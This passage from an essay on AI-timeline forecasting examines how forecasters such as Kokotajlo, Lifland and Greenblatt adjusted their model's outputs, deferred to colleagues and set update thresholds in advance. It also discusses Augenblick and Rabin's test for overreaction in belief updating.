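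All three forecasters also adjusted the model's output after seeing it. Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he considered too confident and lowered to 60%. Choosing parameters blind doesn't prevent motivated updating at this step. But the group published the model's results alongside the final forecasts, so readers can see how far, and in which direction, each forecaster moved the date.

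In the update, Kokotajlo also disclosed that colleagues had influenced one of his estimates. Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied that the gain from AI coding help was doubling about every 3.5 months. He used five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the doubling time was longer. In the simple calculation, this made his Automated Coder date about six months later. Deferring to well-informed colleagues can improve a forecast, but it can also lead a group to agree on a wrong answer. Because Kokotajlo gave his reason, readers who distrust it can redo the calculation with 3.5 months.

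Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecast dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, which is evidence against a constant bias towards early dates. It doesn't rule out a bias that shifts with the mood of the field, since most other forecasters reversed direction at about the same times. By Augenblick and Rabin's measure, repeated reversals can even be a sign of overreaction.

Greenblatt used a stronger safeguard by saying in advance what would change his mind. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, he named the time horizon that would indicate unusually fast progress. When METR's measurement fell well short of it, he lowered his probability of early automation. Amodei set no such threshold for V3's cost before DeepSeek published it, so his claim that the cost was expected is harder to check.

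Forecasters could also make Augenblick and Rabin's test usable by regularly updating their probabilities for many largely unrelated events. Questions asking whether AGI will arrive by 2028, 2030 or 2035 would be too closely related. A question that starts at 50% and eventually resolves produces an average movement of 0.25, so about a dozen would reach the recommended minimum total of 3. To connect any bias with a motive, an investigator would have to compare forecasters who had the same evidence but opposing interests, and find that each group erred in the direction that suited it.
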